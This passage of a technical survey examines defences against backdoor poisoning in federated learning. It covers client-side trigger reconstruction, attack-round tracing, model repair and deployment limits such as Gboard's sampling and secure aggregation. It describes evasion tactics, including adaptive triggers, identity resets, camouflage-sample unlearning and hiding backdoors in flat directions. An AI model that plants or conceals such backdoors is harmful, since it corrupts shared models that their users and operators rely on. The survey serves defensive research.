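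The paper's guarantee has the same gap. It assumes that the noise makes the Hessian nearly full-rank, meaning that almost no flat directions remain. If the attack happens in round $a$ and no other attack follows, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\delta_T - \hat\delta_a\rVert^2 \ge \frac{P\tau s}{K}\sum_{t=a+1}^{T}\eta_t^2\,\Lambda_t$$

Here $\hat\delta$ is the estimate of $\delta$ from the recurrence, $\Lambda_t$ is a lower bound on the squared length of the effect in round $t$, and $P$ is a constant from the assumption about the Hessian. The theorem guarantees that the attack's effect moves at least a certain distance from where it started, but it does not guarantee that the backdoor weakens, because it does not specify the direction. For example, an effect that grows from (0, 1) to (0, 2) moves as far as one that shrinks from (0, 1) to (0, 0).

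A separate theorem shows that training with the noise still converges. Like CRFL's proof, it assumes a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks. It also requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, so there are no flat directions in which an attack could persist.

### How quickly FL-WBC recovers

Sun, Li and colleagues tested FL-WBC on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, five of them malicious. Each round had a 10% chance of being an attack round, in which all five malicious clients trained alongside five honest ones. The attackers used no triggers and tried to make the model mislabel either one or ten specific images that honest clients did not have. The researchers counted the rounds until the model's confidence in the wrong label fell below 50% or, with ten images, until the share it mislabelled fell below its ordinary error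 rate.

With one image and IID data, FL-WBC recovered in one round and reduced main-task accuracy by less than 5%. With non-IID data, where each client had images from about two classes, it took up to five rounds, with a similar loss of accuracy. It could recover within two rounds, but this could reduce accuracy by almost 15%. Sun, Li and colleagues explain that a client with few classes trains only some of the parameters, which leaves more flat directions. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean did not recover within ten rounds, even when the trimmed mean discarded 80% of the updates.

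The attack with ten images was easier to defend against, perhaps because it had to change more of the model. FL-WBC recovered in one round on both kinds of data, and the median recovered in five to eight rounds without any help from clients.

A recovery time of five rounds helps less if attacks are frequent. With a 10% chance of an attack in every round, about 41% of rounds are attack rounds or one of the four that follow. A model in use during training could give the attacker's answer in all of them. If malicious clients took part in every round, the model would have no rounds without an attack in which to recover.

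Sun, Li and colleagues expect the method to extend to backdoors because the recurrence does not depend on the attacker's goal. They are right about the recurrence, but a trigger has to work on thousands of different inputs, so noise that removes the effect of one mislabelled image may not remove the effect of a trigger.

Zhu, Roos and Chen (2023) tested a related method, *LeadFL*, on backdoors. Honest clients add a term to their training loss that changes the Hessian directly, while the server runs an existing defence. The attacks came in bursts, with many malicious clients in some rounds and few in others. LeadFL often reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from above 75% to below 10%. By the recurrence, $I - \eta H$ must be zero to remove the attack, which at a learning rate of 0.1 would require a curvature of 10 in every direction. Zhu and colleagues describe the aim as nullifying the Hessian,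 but a Hessian of zero would preserve the attack.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The method FLIP makes honest clients look for likely triggers and train the model to ignore them. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, build on trigger inversion, a technique for finding the smallest change to an image that makes a model choose a given class. The change consists of a mask $m$, which says how strongly to cover each pixel, and a pattern $p$ to put there. A client searches for the pair that minimises

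$$\mathcal{L}\big(M((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot p),\ y_t\big) + \alpha\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is low when the model $M$ assigns the altered image to the target class $y_t$, and the second is low when the mask is small. A backdoor is a shortcut to one class, so the search should find an unusually small mask for that class.

A client that takes part in a round then proceeds as follows:

1. The first time, it searches for one trigger per target class that works on images of all the other classes. From these searches it estimates which pairs of classes are worth working on. Ten classes have 90 ordered pairs, so this saves a lot of time compared with a full search of each pair. The client keeps the results for later rounds.
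2. For the most promising pairs, it searches for a trigger that turns one class into the other. If it has more than five images of both classes, it does this in both directions.
3. It puts these triggers on clean images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on them together with its ordinary data.
4. It returns its update, and the server averages the updates as usual.

After training, whoever uses the model also rejects any prediction with a confidence below 30% or 40%, depending on the dataset.

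Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested FLIP on non-IID data with 100 clients and ten per round. Four of the ten were malicious in every round, and the attack began after the model had converged. They also removed each half of the defence in turn. The ASR was as follows:

| Version | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.00% | 99.99% | 84.73% |
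| Rejecting uncertain predictions only | 51.75% | 98.53% | 83.13% |
| Training against triggers only | 22.35% | 30.67% | 52.47% |
| Full method | 1.93% | 17.65% | 22.90% |

Local training clearly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it on CIFAR-10. More than half of the triggered images still got the attacker's label until the confidence threshold filtered some of them out. The threshold also rejects correct predictions. Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.8% without a defence, 75.3% with local training alone and 71.3% with both.

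The paper says that all the existing defences it tested fail against this continuous attack, but in its own results Krum had a lower ASR than FLIP on digits (0.1%) and on CIFAR-10 (18.8%), although Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 40%. When each attacker poisoned a single round, FLIP had little advantage because most of the server-side rules also kept the ASR below 10% on CIFAR-10.

FLIP's title calls it a "provable" defence. The proof covers a linear model with one honest and one malicious client. If the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one, the model's loss on triggered inputs is at least as high as it would be without the defence. The theorem does not guarantee that the loss rises by any particular amount, and a client cannot check whether the reconstructed trigger is close enough without knowing the real one. In an experiment that matched these assumptions, the ASR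 under continuous attack fell from 63.8% to 4.9%.

### One mask for all clients

*FedBAP* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also has clients reconstruct a trigger, but they all use the same location for it. In round 100 of 200, every client searches for the smallest mask that sends at least 90% of its images to some class. The server averages these masks and keeps the pixels where the average is at least 0.5. Each client then looks for the pattern inside the shared mask that most changes the network's internal response.

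From then on, participating clients train on correctly labeled images with this pattern before their ordinary training. The model soon learns to ignore the pattern, and the extra training loses its effect while the attackers continue their attack. The server therefore multiplies the loss on these images by a factor that it adjusts every round using the losses clients report.

With ten malicious clients among 100 and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the mean ASR over the last 20 rounds was:

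| Attack | Plain averaging | FLIP | FedBAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 97.88% | 4.37% | 1.55% |
| Poisoning only the layers a backdoor needs | 91.29% | 8.60% | 2.26% |
| Trigger that adapts to the global model (A3FL) | 100.00% | 100.00% | 2.40% |

FLIP did better here against a fixed patch than in its own paper, probably because malicious clients made up about 10% of each round's participants instead of 40%. However, a low mean ASR can hide brief failures. In a test on IID data, FLIP's ASR averaged 10.3% but reached 94.8% in at least one of the 20 rounds. In the paper's main comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where 10% of clients were malicious, FedBAP's highest ASR was 12.1%.

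The two defences differ most in their results against A3FL, which adjusts its trigger so that it still works on a model being trained to unlearn it. FLIP had no effect on this attack. Dao and colleagues found an error in the official A3FL code that allows impossible pixel values, making the attack look stronger. Yan and colleagues wrote their own version with reference to that code, so it may have the same error. After Dao and colleagues fixed the error, A3FL still reached an ASR of 96.9% under plain averaging, so it remains a serious test.

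Yan and colleagues also tested FedBAP against the fixed-patch attack with parts of the defence removed. Without the adaptive factor, which steadily increases the weight of the extra training, the ASR was 97.3%, about as high as with no defence. With a random pattern in place of the optimised one, it was only 2.3%. Most of the protection therefore came from the adaptive factor, and searching for the most disruptive pattern added little.

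FedBAP also raised main-task accuracy from 85.8% to 90.0%, which Yan and colleagues attribute to more robust features. Extra training is a simpler explanation, since clients made 12 passes over their data per round instead of two. Without the adaptive factor, accuracy still reached 89.5%, even though the backdoor survived.

The right setting for the factor depends on the attack. When 40% of clients used A3FL, the backdoor returned during training if the factor rose too slowly. A step size of 3 suppressed the backdoor, but a step size of 4 noticeably reduced accuracy. A defender would have to choose the step size without knowing which attack to expect.

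### Resetting layers

FLIP and FedBAP depend on finding something close to the trigger. *Fed-CBE* (Li, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) does not look for one. It is a response to attackers who build up a backdoor together over many rounds, and honest clients remove what has accumulated in three ways:

- They periodically reset some of the network's deeper layers, alternating between them. A reset removes the attack's effect on those parameters even where the loss is flat.
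- They train the model to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. If a loan model gives the correct status a probability of 92%, each of the eight other statuses should get 1%. A backdoor makes one wrong class easier to reach than the others, and this training works against it without any knowledge of the trigger.
- They use knowledge distillation to restore what the resets destroyed. The client trains the new model to imitate the outputs of local models it saved in earlier rounds.

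On three datasets, Li and colleagues report an attack success rate that is close to zero in most settings and low when many clients are malicious, with no loss of main-task accuracy.

The distillation step has two possible weaknesses. First, a saved local model may contain the backdoor if the client trained it from a poisoned global model. Imitating it on clean inputs would pass on less of the backdoor than copying its parameters, but might still pass on some. Second, a phone that takes part only once has no earlier models to learn from. *FedDefender* (2023) avoids the second problem by distilling from the global model. It also changes local training to make honest clients more tolerant of poisoning, and it is meant to support server-side defences rather than replace them.

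### When only some clients follow the procedure

All these defences act through the average, so their strength depends on how many of the sampled clients use them. Suppose a share $h$ of the clients in each round completely erases the attack's effect and the rest return it unchanged. A share $1 - h$ then remains after averaging. If attackers add an effect of size 1 in every round, the total levels off at

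$$\frac{1}{h}$$

With six of ten clients following the procedure, the total never exceeds about 1.7. With one in ten, it approaches 10, and with none, it reaches 100 after 100 rounds and keeps growing. Real defences erase only part of the effect, so the limit would be higher. But even partial adoption makes the attack's effect level off instead of growing without limit, which is valuable against slow poisoning.

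The published tests assume that every honest client runs the defence. That meant five of ten clients in FL-WBC's attack rounds and six of ten in FLIP's main tests. In a real deployment, a user may switch the defence off to save battery, and the server cannot easily tell whether a client ran it. Secure aggregation makes checking harder, but it does not interfere with FL-WBC or FLIP, because both need only the average of the updates.

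Honest clients may also have poisoned data, as in the attack that Zhao and colleagues studied. Such a client could train on a reconstructed trigger with the correct labels while also training on its own records, which pair the same trigger with the wrong labels. In the calculation above, that client would add to the effect as well as remove it.

### The extra work for clients

FL-WBC requires little extra computation or memory. A client has to draw random numbers and store two earlier copies of the model's parameters, which take about 90 megabytes for a network with 11 million parameters. FLIP requires more computation because it adds 64 images with triggers to the usual 64 in each batch, which roughly doubles the training work, not counting the searches.

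FedBAP requires far more computation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a client took part in about 20 of the 200 rounds and made two passes over its data each time, or about 40 passes in total. The search for a mask takes 100 passes for each of the ten classes, and the search for a pattern takes another 100, which makes 1,100. Every client has to make these passes in round 100, not only the ten sampled for that round. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the number rises to 10,100.

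A bank could run such a search overnight, but it is hard to imagine on phones, because the server would have to wait for every device. Dao and colleagues point out that real servers may set time limits for local training, and a client that exceeds its limit contributes nothing to the round. Their benchmark includes a client-side defence, but their main comparisons cover only server-side defences. Much of the evidence for client-side methods therefore comes from the researchers who proposed them or from competitors.

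### Attackers who know the procedure

A malicious client receives the same instructions as honest clients, so it knows which defence they are using. Sun, Li and colleagues argue that this does not help against FL-WBC, because the attacker cannot predict the random noise, the honest clients' data or which clients the server will pick next, but they did not test this. An attacker may not need to predict the noise if it can plant a backdoor that tolerates noise, for example by adding similar noise during its own training.

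Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about FLIP. The malicious clients reconstructed triggers as the honest ones did and added them to their poisoned data. The ASR stayed at 0.6% on digits, 18.9% on clothing and 14.0% on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 60%. This attacker used the triggers that honest clients were already training against. An attacker would do better to choose a trigger that the search tends to miss, and A3FL's success against FLIP suggests that such triggers exist. Zhang, Tao and colleagues studied only fixed patches and left other kinds of trigger, such as reflections, to future work.

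FedBAP gives attackers more opportunities because the server relies on the masks that clients submit. If 40% of clients are malicious and submit empty masks, a pixel stays in the shared mask only if the honest clients' masks average at least 0.83 there, instead of 0.5. Malicious clients can also see from the finished mask where on the image honest clients will be training. Clients compute the mask only once, in round 100, so an attacker could wait until then and put a new trigger somewhere else.

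## Tracing the attack and repairing the model

A server's operator may discover a backdoor only after someone has used it. By then, changing honest clients' local training may be too late or not enough. The operator has to find out who planted the backdoor and repair the model. If someone has captured an input with the trigger, the operator can run it through the server's saved models to see when the backdoor appeared.

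### Finding the attack rounds

*Never Too Late* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) addresses attackers who alternate between poisoned and honest rounds. The server keeps every global model, every update and a list of each round's participants. It also needs one captured input containing the trigger, but it does not need to know which part is the trigger.

The server runs the captured input through every saved model and compares each output with the final model's output. It calculates the angle and straight-line distance between the two outputs, as well as their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To identify an attack round, the server looks for sudden changes from one model to the next. Similarity alone is not enough, because later models inherit the backdoor.

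For example, the captured input might be a loan application with ten mortgage accounts, to which the final model gives a 95% probability of being "Charged Off". In the models saved after rounds 39 to 44, that probability is 3%, 4%, 35%, 33%, 32% and 70%. The jumps suggest attacks in rounds 41 and 44. Three standard anomaly detectors search for such jumps, and the server flags a round by majority vote.

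Zeng and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and clothing images, with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. About 80% of the rounds the method flagged contained an attack. They call this figure accuracy, but it is precision. The method found only 35% to 70% of all attack rounds. It usually found a smaller share when there were more attack rounds, because later attacks hardly changed a model that already had the backdoor.

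### From attack rounds to attackers

The server then counts how many flagged rounds each client took part in and marks the clients that appear repeatedly. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a malicious client is at least five times as likely as an honest one to be in an attack round, and therefore 25 times as likely to be in two. But honest clients far outnumber malicious ones. With three attackers among 100 clients, a client seen twice is still slightly more likely to be honest, because the odds that it is malicious are 25 × 3/97, or about 0.77 to 1. A third appearance raises the odds to almost 4 to 1.

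The paper's headline accuracy for identifying attackers is about 50%, but results varied widely. With three attackers using the whole trigger on images of digits, the method found 83% of them, and 69% of the clients it accused were attackers. With ten attackers each using part of the trigger on images of clothing, these figures fell to 41% and 46%. In the second case, the server would catch about four of the ten attackers and accuse about five honest clients. That might justify a closer look at the accused clients, but it is weak evidence for expelling a bank from a consortium.

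Attackers can also avoid appearing repeatedly by using each malicious client only once. Five attack rounds with three attackers each then require 15 malicious clients, and Zeng and colleagues found that the resulting backdoor is weaker and fades sooner.

### Measuring each client's influence

FLForensics, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, examines what each client's updates did to the captured input. Let $\ell(x, y; w_t)$ be the loss of the model in round $t$ on the captured input $x$ with the attacker's label $y$. This loss falls as the backdoor gets stronger. Client $i$'s influence score is

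$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\,\nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^\top \Delta_t^i$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the server learning rate, $\Delta_t^i$ is the client's update, and the sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part. For a model with one parameter, suppose the gradient is −2, the client's update is +0.3 and $\alpha_t$ is 1. The client scores 0.6 for that round, because its update alone would lower the loss by about 0.6.

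An honest client can also score highly if it has many examples of the attacker's chosen class. The server therefore calculates a second score, using random noise instead of the captured input. An honest client with many such examples pushes almost any input towards that class, so both its scores should be high, whereas a malicious client should score highly mainly on the captured input. The server clusters clients by their two scores and flags as malicious those whose second score is low relative to the first.

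In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious and poisoned every round, and FLForensics classified at least 95% of clients correctly. Its accuracy fell to 70% with a tiny or all-black trigger, but those attacks had almost no effect on the model. When each malicious client attacked with a probability of 20% per round, FLForensics missed 35% of them, but the ASR was only 20%. The paper concludes that attackers have to poison often for the backdoor to work, which makes them traceable.

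A short, concentrated attack may avoid this dilemma. In one of Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the attackers poisoned rounds 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56. FLForensics normally saves only every tenth round, so its records would include only one of those five rounds.

Small federations and subtle poisoning also make tracing harder. *FedAttr* (2026), which attributes watermarks in language models to individual clients, found that FLForensics' clustering treated all the clients as noise when there were only ten, so FedAttr used a different clustering method. *UTrace* (2024), a tracing method for private collaborative learning, was less successful against attackers who slightly altered their training samples but kept the correct labels.

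### Subtracting the poisoned updates

Once it has a list of suspects, the server in *Never Too Late* subtracts their updates from the final model:

$$\hat w = \rho\left(w_T - \sum_{t \in T_a}\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{k \in A_t}\Delta_t^k\right)$$

Here $T_a$ is the set of flagged rounds, $S_t$ the clients in round $t$, and $A_t$ the suspects among them. The factor $\rho$ rescales the result to make up for the missing updates. Zeng and colleagues report the following results:

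| Images and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, whole trigger | 97.6% | 5.6% | 98.5% | 96.9% |
| Digits, divided trigger | 98.4% | 18.0% | 98.9% | 95.5% |
| Clothing, whole trigger | 99.5% | 8.0% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| Clothing, divided trigger | 99.8% | 18.9% | 85.3% | 79.9% |

The repair worked fairly well even though the tracing was incomplete. The abstract reports a performance loss of 5% to 6%, which matches the results on clothing. The loss on digits was smaller.

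However, subtracting the attackers' updates leaves the honest updates unchanged, and honest clients computed those from a poisoned model after the first attack. The paper's bound on the repair error does not include this effect, because it compares the repaired model with one built from the same honest updates.

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tried rebuilding a model by replaying only the honest clients' stored updates, which under plain averaging is nearly the same as subtracting the attackers' updates. The rebuilt model did little better than random guessing. In those experiments the attackers had poisoned every round, often with scaled-up updates. Subtraction probably worked for Zeng and colleagues because only a few clients had poisoned a few rounds late in training, so the honest updates needed little correction.

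### Rolling back and retraining

The server can avoid this problem by restoring a model from before the first attack and continuing without the attackers. Honest clients then have to repeat the later rounds, which means about 100 rounds if the attack began in round 400 of 500, but over 460 if it began in round 40.

Cao, Jia and colleagues point out that the server may not know when the attack began. *Never Too Late* could help, because the attack rounds it misses tend to be later ones. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) suggests that recovery need not start from a perfectly clean model. It rolls back to a model that the attackers had affected only slightly, and reports results comparable to restarting from the initial model, in far fewer rounds.

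Retraining from scratch doesn't require knowing when the attack happened, but clients must repeat all the training. Its success is also limited by how accurately the attackers were traced. In one CIFAR-10 test, FLForensics missed 10% of the attackers, and retraining without the clients it flagged reduced the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

### Estimating the retraining from stored updates

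FedRecover approximates retraining while asking clients for much less work. The server starts again from the initial model, leaves out the detected attackers, and estimates what each remaining client would have sent. Let $\bar w_t$ and $\bar g_t^i$ be the global model and client $i$'s update, written as a gradient, from round $t$ of the original run. If the recovered model is now $\hat w_t$, the estimate is

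$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + \tilde H_t^i(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

where $\tilde H_t^i$ approximates the client's Hessian. Cao, Jia and colleagues found that a single Hessian for all clients, as in FLDetector, could make the recovered model almost useless, so FedRecover estimates one for each client.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which was 2.0 in some round of the original run and is 1.6 in the recovery. A client sent a gradient of 0.50 in that round, and the estimated curvature of its loss is 0.5. The server uses 0.50 + 0.5 × (1.6 − 2.0) = 0.30 in place of a new gradient from the client.

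Small errors could build up over hundreds of rounds, so clients compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. The server also requests a real update from a client whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value. Not counting these extra requests, clients compute updates in 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 rounds of a 2,000-round recovery, which cuts their work by 89%.

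In an experiment on digit classification using trimmed-mean aggregation, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor with an attack success rate of 100%. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced that rate to 1%, with a test error of 7%. FedRecover saved clients 88% of the work on average, but the server had to store every client's updates.

Cao, Jia and colleagues also prove a limit on the difference from full retraining. If the server has detected every attacker, uses plain averaging, and makes an error of at most $M$ in each estimate, the distance between the two models eventually stays below

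$$\frac{\eta M}{1 - \sqrt{1 - \eta\mu}}$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a minimum curvature $\mu$ of 1, this is about $2M$, so the errors do not grow without limit. But the proof requires a strongly convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks.

FedRecover's main experiments assume that the server has found every attacker. When the server missed some, FedRecover still matched retraining in most tests of an attack meant to lower accuracy, but it did worse under plain averaging if 40% or more of the attackers went undetected. In a backdoor test with the trimmed mean, the ASR stayed low even when the undetected attackers scaled up their updates further. Tracing that finds only half the attackers may therefore be good enough if a robust aggregation rule can limit the effect of the rest.

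FedRecover suits a stable consortium better than a phone network. Its experiments included all clients in every round, so the server had a full series of updates from each client to correct. If a phone took part only once, the server has a single update from it, and the phone may no longer be available for the rounds that require real updates.

### Unlearning a malicious client

Federated unlearning removes the influence of a client's data from a trained model, often because the client has withdrawn for privacy reasons. Cao, Jia and colleagues note that recovery from poisoning is a version of the same task. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) uses a backdoor to test whether unlearning has worked. The repaired model must classify triggered images correctly as well as stop giving them the attacker's label. A low ASR does not guarantee correct labels, because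 a model could misclassify every triggered image as a third class.

Attackers can also exploit unlearning. In *BadFU* (2025), a malicious client trains on backdoor samples together with camouflage samples that keep the backdoor dormant. The client later asks the server to unlearn the camouflage samples, which activates the backdoor. The request follows the rules, since the client did train on those samples. A server that honours such requests therefore has to retest the model for backdoors afterwards.

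### Reversing the updates of rarely active neurons

A server without stored updates can still try to repair the finished model. *FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) relies on the same observation as MASA, that backdoors mostly use parts of the network that are nearly inactive on clean inputs. The server needs a small set of clean images and the initial weights of the first fully connected layer after the convolutional ones.

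After training, the server measures how active each input to this layer is on the clean images. For inputs below a threshold, it reverses the whole change that training made to their weights:

$$w^* = w_0 - \Delta w \quad\text{instead of}\quad w_0 + \Delta w$$

It then raises the threshold step by step until accuracy on the clean images has fallen by a set amount, at most 3.5 percentage points in the experiments.

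Suppose a neuron's weight toward the attacker's class started at 0.10 and ended at 0.60. Pruning, the usual alternative, sets the weight to 0, while FLAIN subtracts the 0.50 increase from the starting value, giving −0.40. Either change has little effect on clean inputs, because the neuron's activity is close to zero. If the trigger raises the activity to 3, the original weight adds 1.8 to the score of the attacker's class. After pruning, the neuron adds nothing. After FLAIN, it subtracts 1.2, which can offset other parts of the backdoor that the repair missed.

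Ding and colleagues tested this with ten clients, four of them malicious. These are the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three target classes:

| Data and trigger | Measure | No repair | Pruning | FLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID, whole trigger | ASR | 97.3% | 54.6% | 0.1% |
| IID, whole trigger | Accuracy | 85.1% | 83.0% | 83.7% |
| Non-IID, divided trigger | ASR | 94.5% | 86.7% | 1.8% |
| Non-IID, divided trigger | Accuracy | 79.1% | 73.6% | 76.0% |

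FLAIN does not need an honest majority, and it still worked when half the clients were malicious. But the attackers in these tests used fixed pixel patterns and did not try to evade the repair. An attacker who knew about it could train the backdoor to use neurons that are also active on clean images, and reversing the updates to those neurons would damage the main task.

### Pairing detection with fine-tuning

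Fine-tuning on clean data is simpler but requires more of it. On digits, Cao, Jia and colleagues needed about 1,000 clean images to match FedRecover. Accuracy was much lower when the mix of classes in those images differed from the mix in the clients' data.

*Hammer and Anvil* adds a detector or robust rule to fine-tuning, because an attack strong enough to survive fine-tuning should be easier to detect. Suppose the detector or rule stops attacks whose average deviation $\delta$ from honest updates is above $\delta_1$, and fine-tuning removes those below $\delta_2$. If $\delta_1$ is 3 and $\delta_2$ is 4, no attack gets past both. If $\delta_2$ is 2 instead, an attacker can succeed with a deviation of 2.5.

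The argument requires an honest majority and clean data that resemble the clients' own. It also depends on $\delta_2$ being at least as large as $\delta_1$, which the paper offers as a conjecture and tests by experiment. The attackers again knew the defence and all the honest updates. The table shows the smallest number of malicious clients among 20 that broke each pairing on CIFAR-10, or the result with eight, the most tested, if none did:

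| Fine-tuning paired with | Malicious clients | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 8, not broken | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 8, not broken | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics (keeps the 30% of models that stand out least) | 8, not broken | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means (takes the median of group averages) | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The three successful pairings all reject suspicious updates. The two that only limit an update's influence failed, probably because the influence they allowed was still more than fine-tuning could remove. The type of first defence therefore matters more than implied by the theory, which treats detection and robust averaging as equivalent.

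"Not broken" is also a generous description, because the paper treats any ASR below 50% as a successful defence. On non-IID data, the three ASRs against the informed attackers ranged from 12.6% to 37.9%, so more than a third of triggered images could still get the attacker's label. Ordinary error explains little of this, because the same pairings kept the ASR at 3% to 4% in 11 of 12 tests with older attacks.

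The distance $\delta$ alone may not be enough to predict whether fine-tuning will remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning trains on clean data, so it hardly corrects parameters in directions where the clean loss is flat, and two backdoors with the same $\delta$ could differ greatly in how well they survive. The attackers in these experiments mainly tried to get the largest possible deviation past the detector. An attacker who also aimed for flat directions would be a harder test. Slow poisoning also makes prediction harder, because $\delta$ describes one round and fine-tuning has to remove whatever has built up since it last ran.

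### Whether a removed backdoor can return

A repaired model can have a low ASR and still contain traces of the backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that attackers can use these traces to reactivate the backdoor, in one case with only query access to the model.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) measured how easily a backdoor returns when training continues on poisoned data. The researchers repaired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, then fine-tuned it on 10 to 500 new poisoned samples. After repair by pruning-based methods, as few as 50 samples restored a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after repair by the paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses.

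Both studies concern centrally trained models and an attacker who acts again, so they do not show that a backdoor returns during purely honest training. In federated learning, however, an attacker the server failed to trace may still be taking part. Averaging would dilute that client's new poison, but the client could send it in many rounds. Retraining from a clean starting point leaves no old backdoor to revive, although the same client could still try to plant a new one.

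## What keeping a record demands of a deployment

Retraining without a malicious client works only if the client cannot return under a new name, and a defence can score a client's history only if that client has taken part in earlier rounds. Most defences that span rounds also assume that the server can read every update and has room to store the data they need. A consortium of banks can meet most of these conditions, but a network of phones often cannot, partly because its operator has limited what the server can learn about any one phone.

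### How often a client comes back

If a server samples $m$ of $N$ clients in each of $T$ rounds, a client takes part $mT/N$ times on average. With 100 clients, ten per round and 200 rounds, that is 20 appearances, enough for any history-based detector. With a million phones, 1,000 per round and 1,000 rounds, the average is one. About 37% of the phones never take part, another 37% do so once, and only 0.4% reach the five appearances that FedMAST needs before its drift check can flag a client.

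Real phone networks look more like the second case. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trains the models that predict the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. The number of phones is Google's estimate, and the averages follow from the other columns.

| Setting | Clients | Per round | Rounds | Average appearances | Most for one client |
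|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 6,500 | 530 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Gboard, English (US) | 13 million | 6,500 | 2,800 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Gboard, Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 6,500 | 3,600 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Twelve banks (hypothetical) | 12 | 12 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Training the Brazilian model took 3,600 rounds, but a phone that followed the rules could take part in at most three, so FedMAST's drift check would never have flagged any phone.

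Google deliberately keeps these numbers low because its differential privacy guarantee is stronger when each phone takes part rarely and at long intervals. A timer on each phone stops it from rejoining for two to six days, though an attacker who has modified the software might rejoin sooner. To give a detector longer histories, Google would have to accept a weaker guarantee or add more noise.

Phones don't take part equally often, either. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese keyboard model over 3,000 rounds. Phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be chosen. An attacker who kept phones plugged in and connected all day would therefore control a larger share of the updates than of the phones.

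Some evidence from watermark tracing shows that a verdict on a client is weaker when it rests on fewer rounds. In *FedAttr*, the signal that identified a client was 14.5 when the client took part in all ten rounds and 10.8 when it took part in about five. These values are roughly proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, which would put the signal at about 4.6 after one round.

Consortia have the opposite problem. Daly and colleagues mention federated systems that train on hospitals' medical records and on banks' fraud data. If every member joins every round, histories build up quickly, but there are few members to compare. Even if all twelve banks in a consortium were honest, FedMAST's percentile rule could still flag the one or two most unusual.

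### Recognising the same client

The server must also be able to recognize returning clients to keep a record of them. Subramanian and colleagues state that FedMAST requires stable pseudonymous identifiers, and they leave attackers who reset their identity to future work. Such an attacker, appearing 20 times in 200 rounds, could change its name after every fourth appearance and never become eligible for a drift flag, using only five names in all. A server that gives new clients neutral trust has a similar weakness, because a client can erase a bad record by changing its name.

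Karimireddy and colleagues recommend preregistration, which suits banks because an attacker cannot easily set up new ones. On phones, registration may only require creating an account. *FGLP* (2021), a system that predicts users' locations, makes each new phone register so that the server can link updates from the same user into a history. This does not stop one person from registering many phones.

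In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues at Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so they relied on Android's remote attestation instead of user accounts. The device produces signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running, which helps the server reject emulators and altered apps. An attacker may therefore need real phones rather than free accounts.

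But attestation checks only the device and its software, not its owner's intentions. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that someone could run a "content farm" of unmodified phones and feed them chosen data, which their design does not address. A valid attestation also doesn't have to reveal whether the same phone took part last week. Some designs deliberately prevent the server from finding out. In *FedPoP* (2025), a client can prove that it helped train a model, but nobody can link two proofs from the same client.

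Attestation can also cover the training itself. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) adds a trusted recorder that measures the client's program while it trains. The tests included attackers who redirected the program to a malicious optimiser. On Raspberry Pi computers, the recorder increased running time moderately and memory use very little. However, checking the code would not expose a client that runs the correct program on falsified loan records, which is enough to create a backdoor.

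### What secure aggregation leaves visible

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that most detectors compare. In principle, the clients and server could run a detector as a joint encrypted computation, but *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) considers the overhead prohibitive for most existing defences.

BaFFLe still works, because it compares only global models. A server that can identify each round's participants can also count how often each client was present in suspected attack rounds, as *Never Too Late* does. However, it cannot then subtract the suspects' updates, because it never had access to them.

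Clients can clip their own updates. For two of the Gboard models, each phone clipped its update before secure aggregation hid it. This protects the privacy of people whose phones follow the instructions, but a malicious phone can skip the clipping, and the server cannot detect this. Xu and colleagues also found training with secure aggregation notably slower.

A zero-knowledge proof closes this gap. It convinces the server that a hidden update obeys a limit without revealing anything else about the update.

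### One round with hidden updates and proofs

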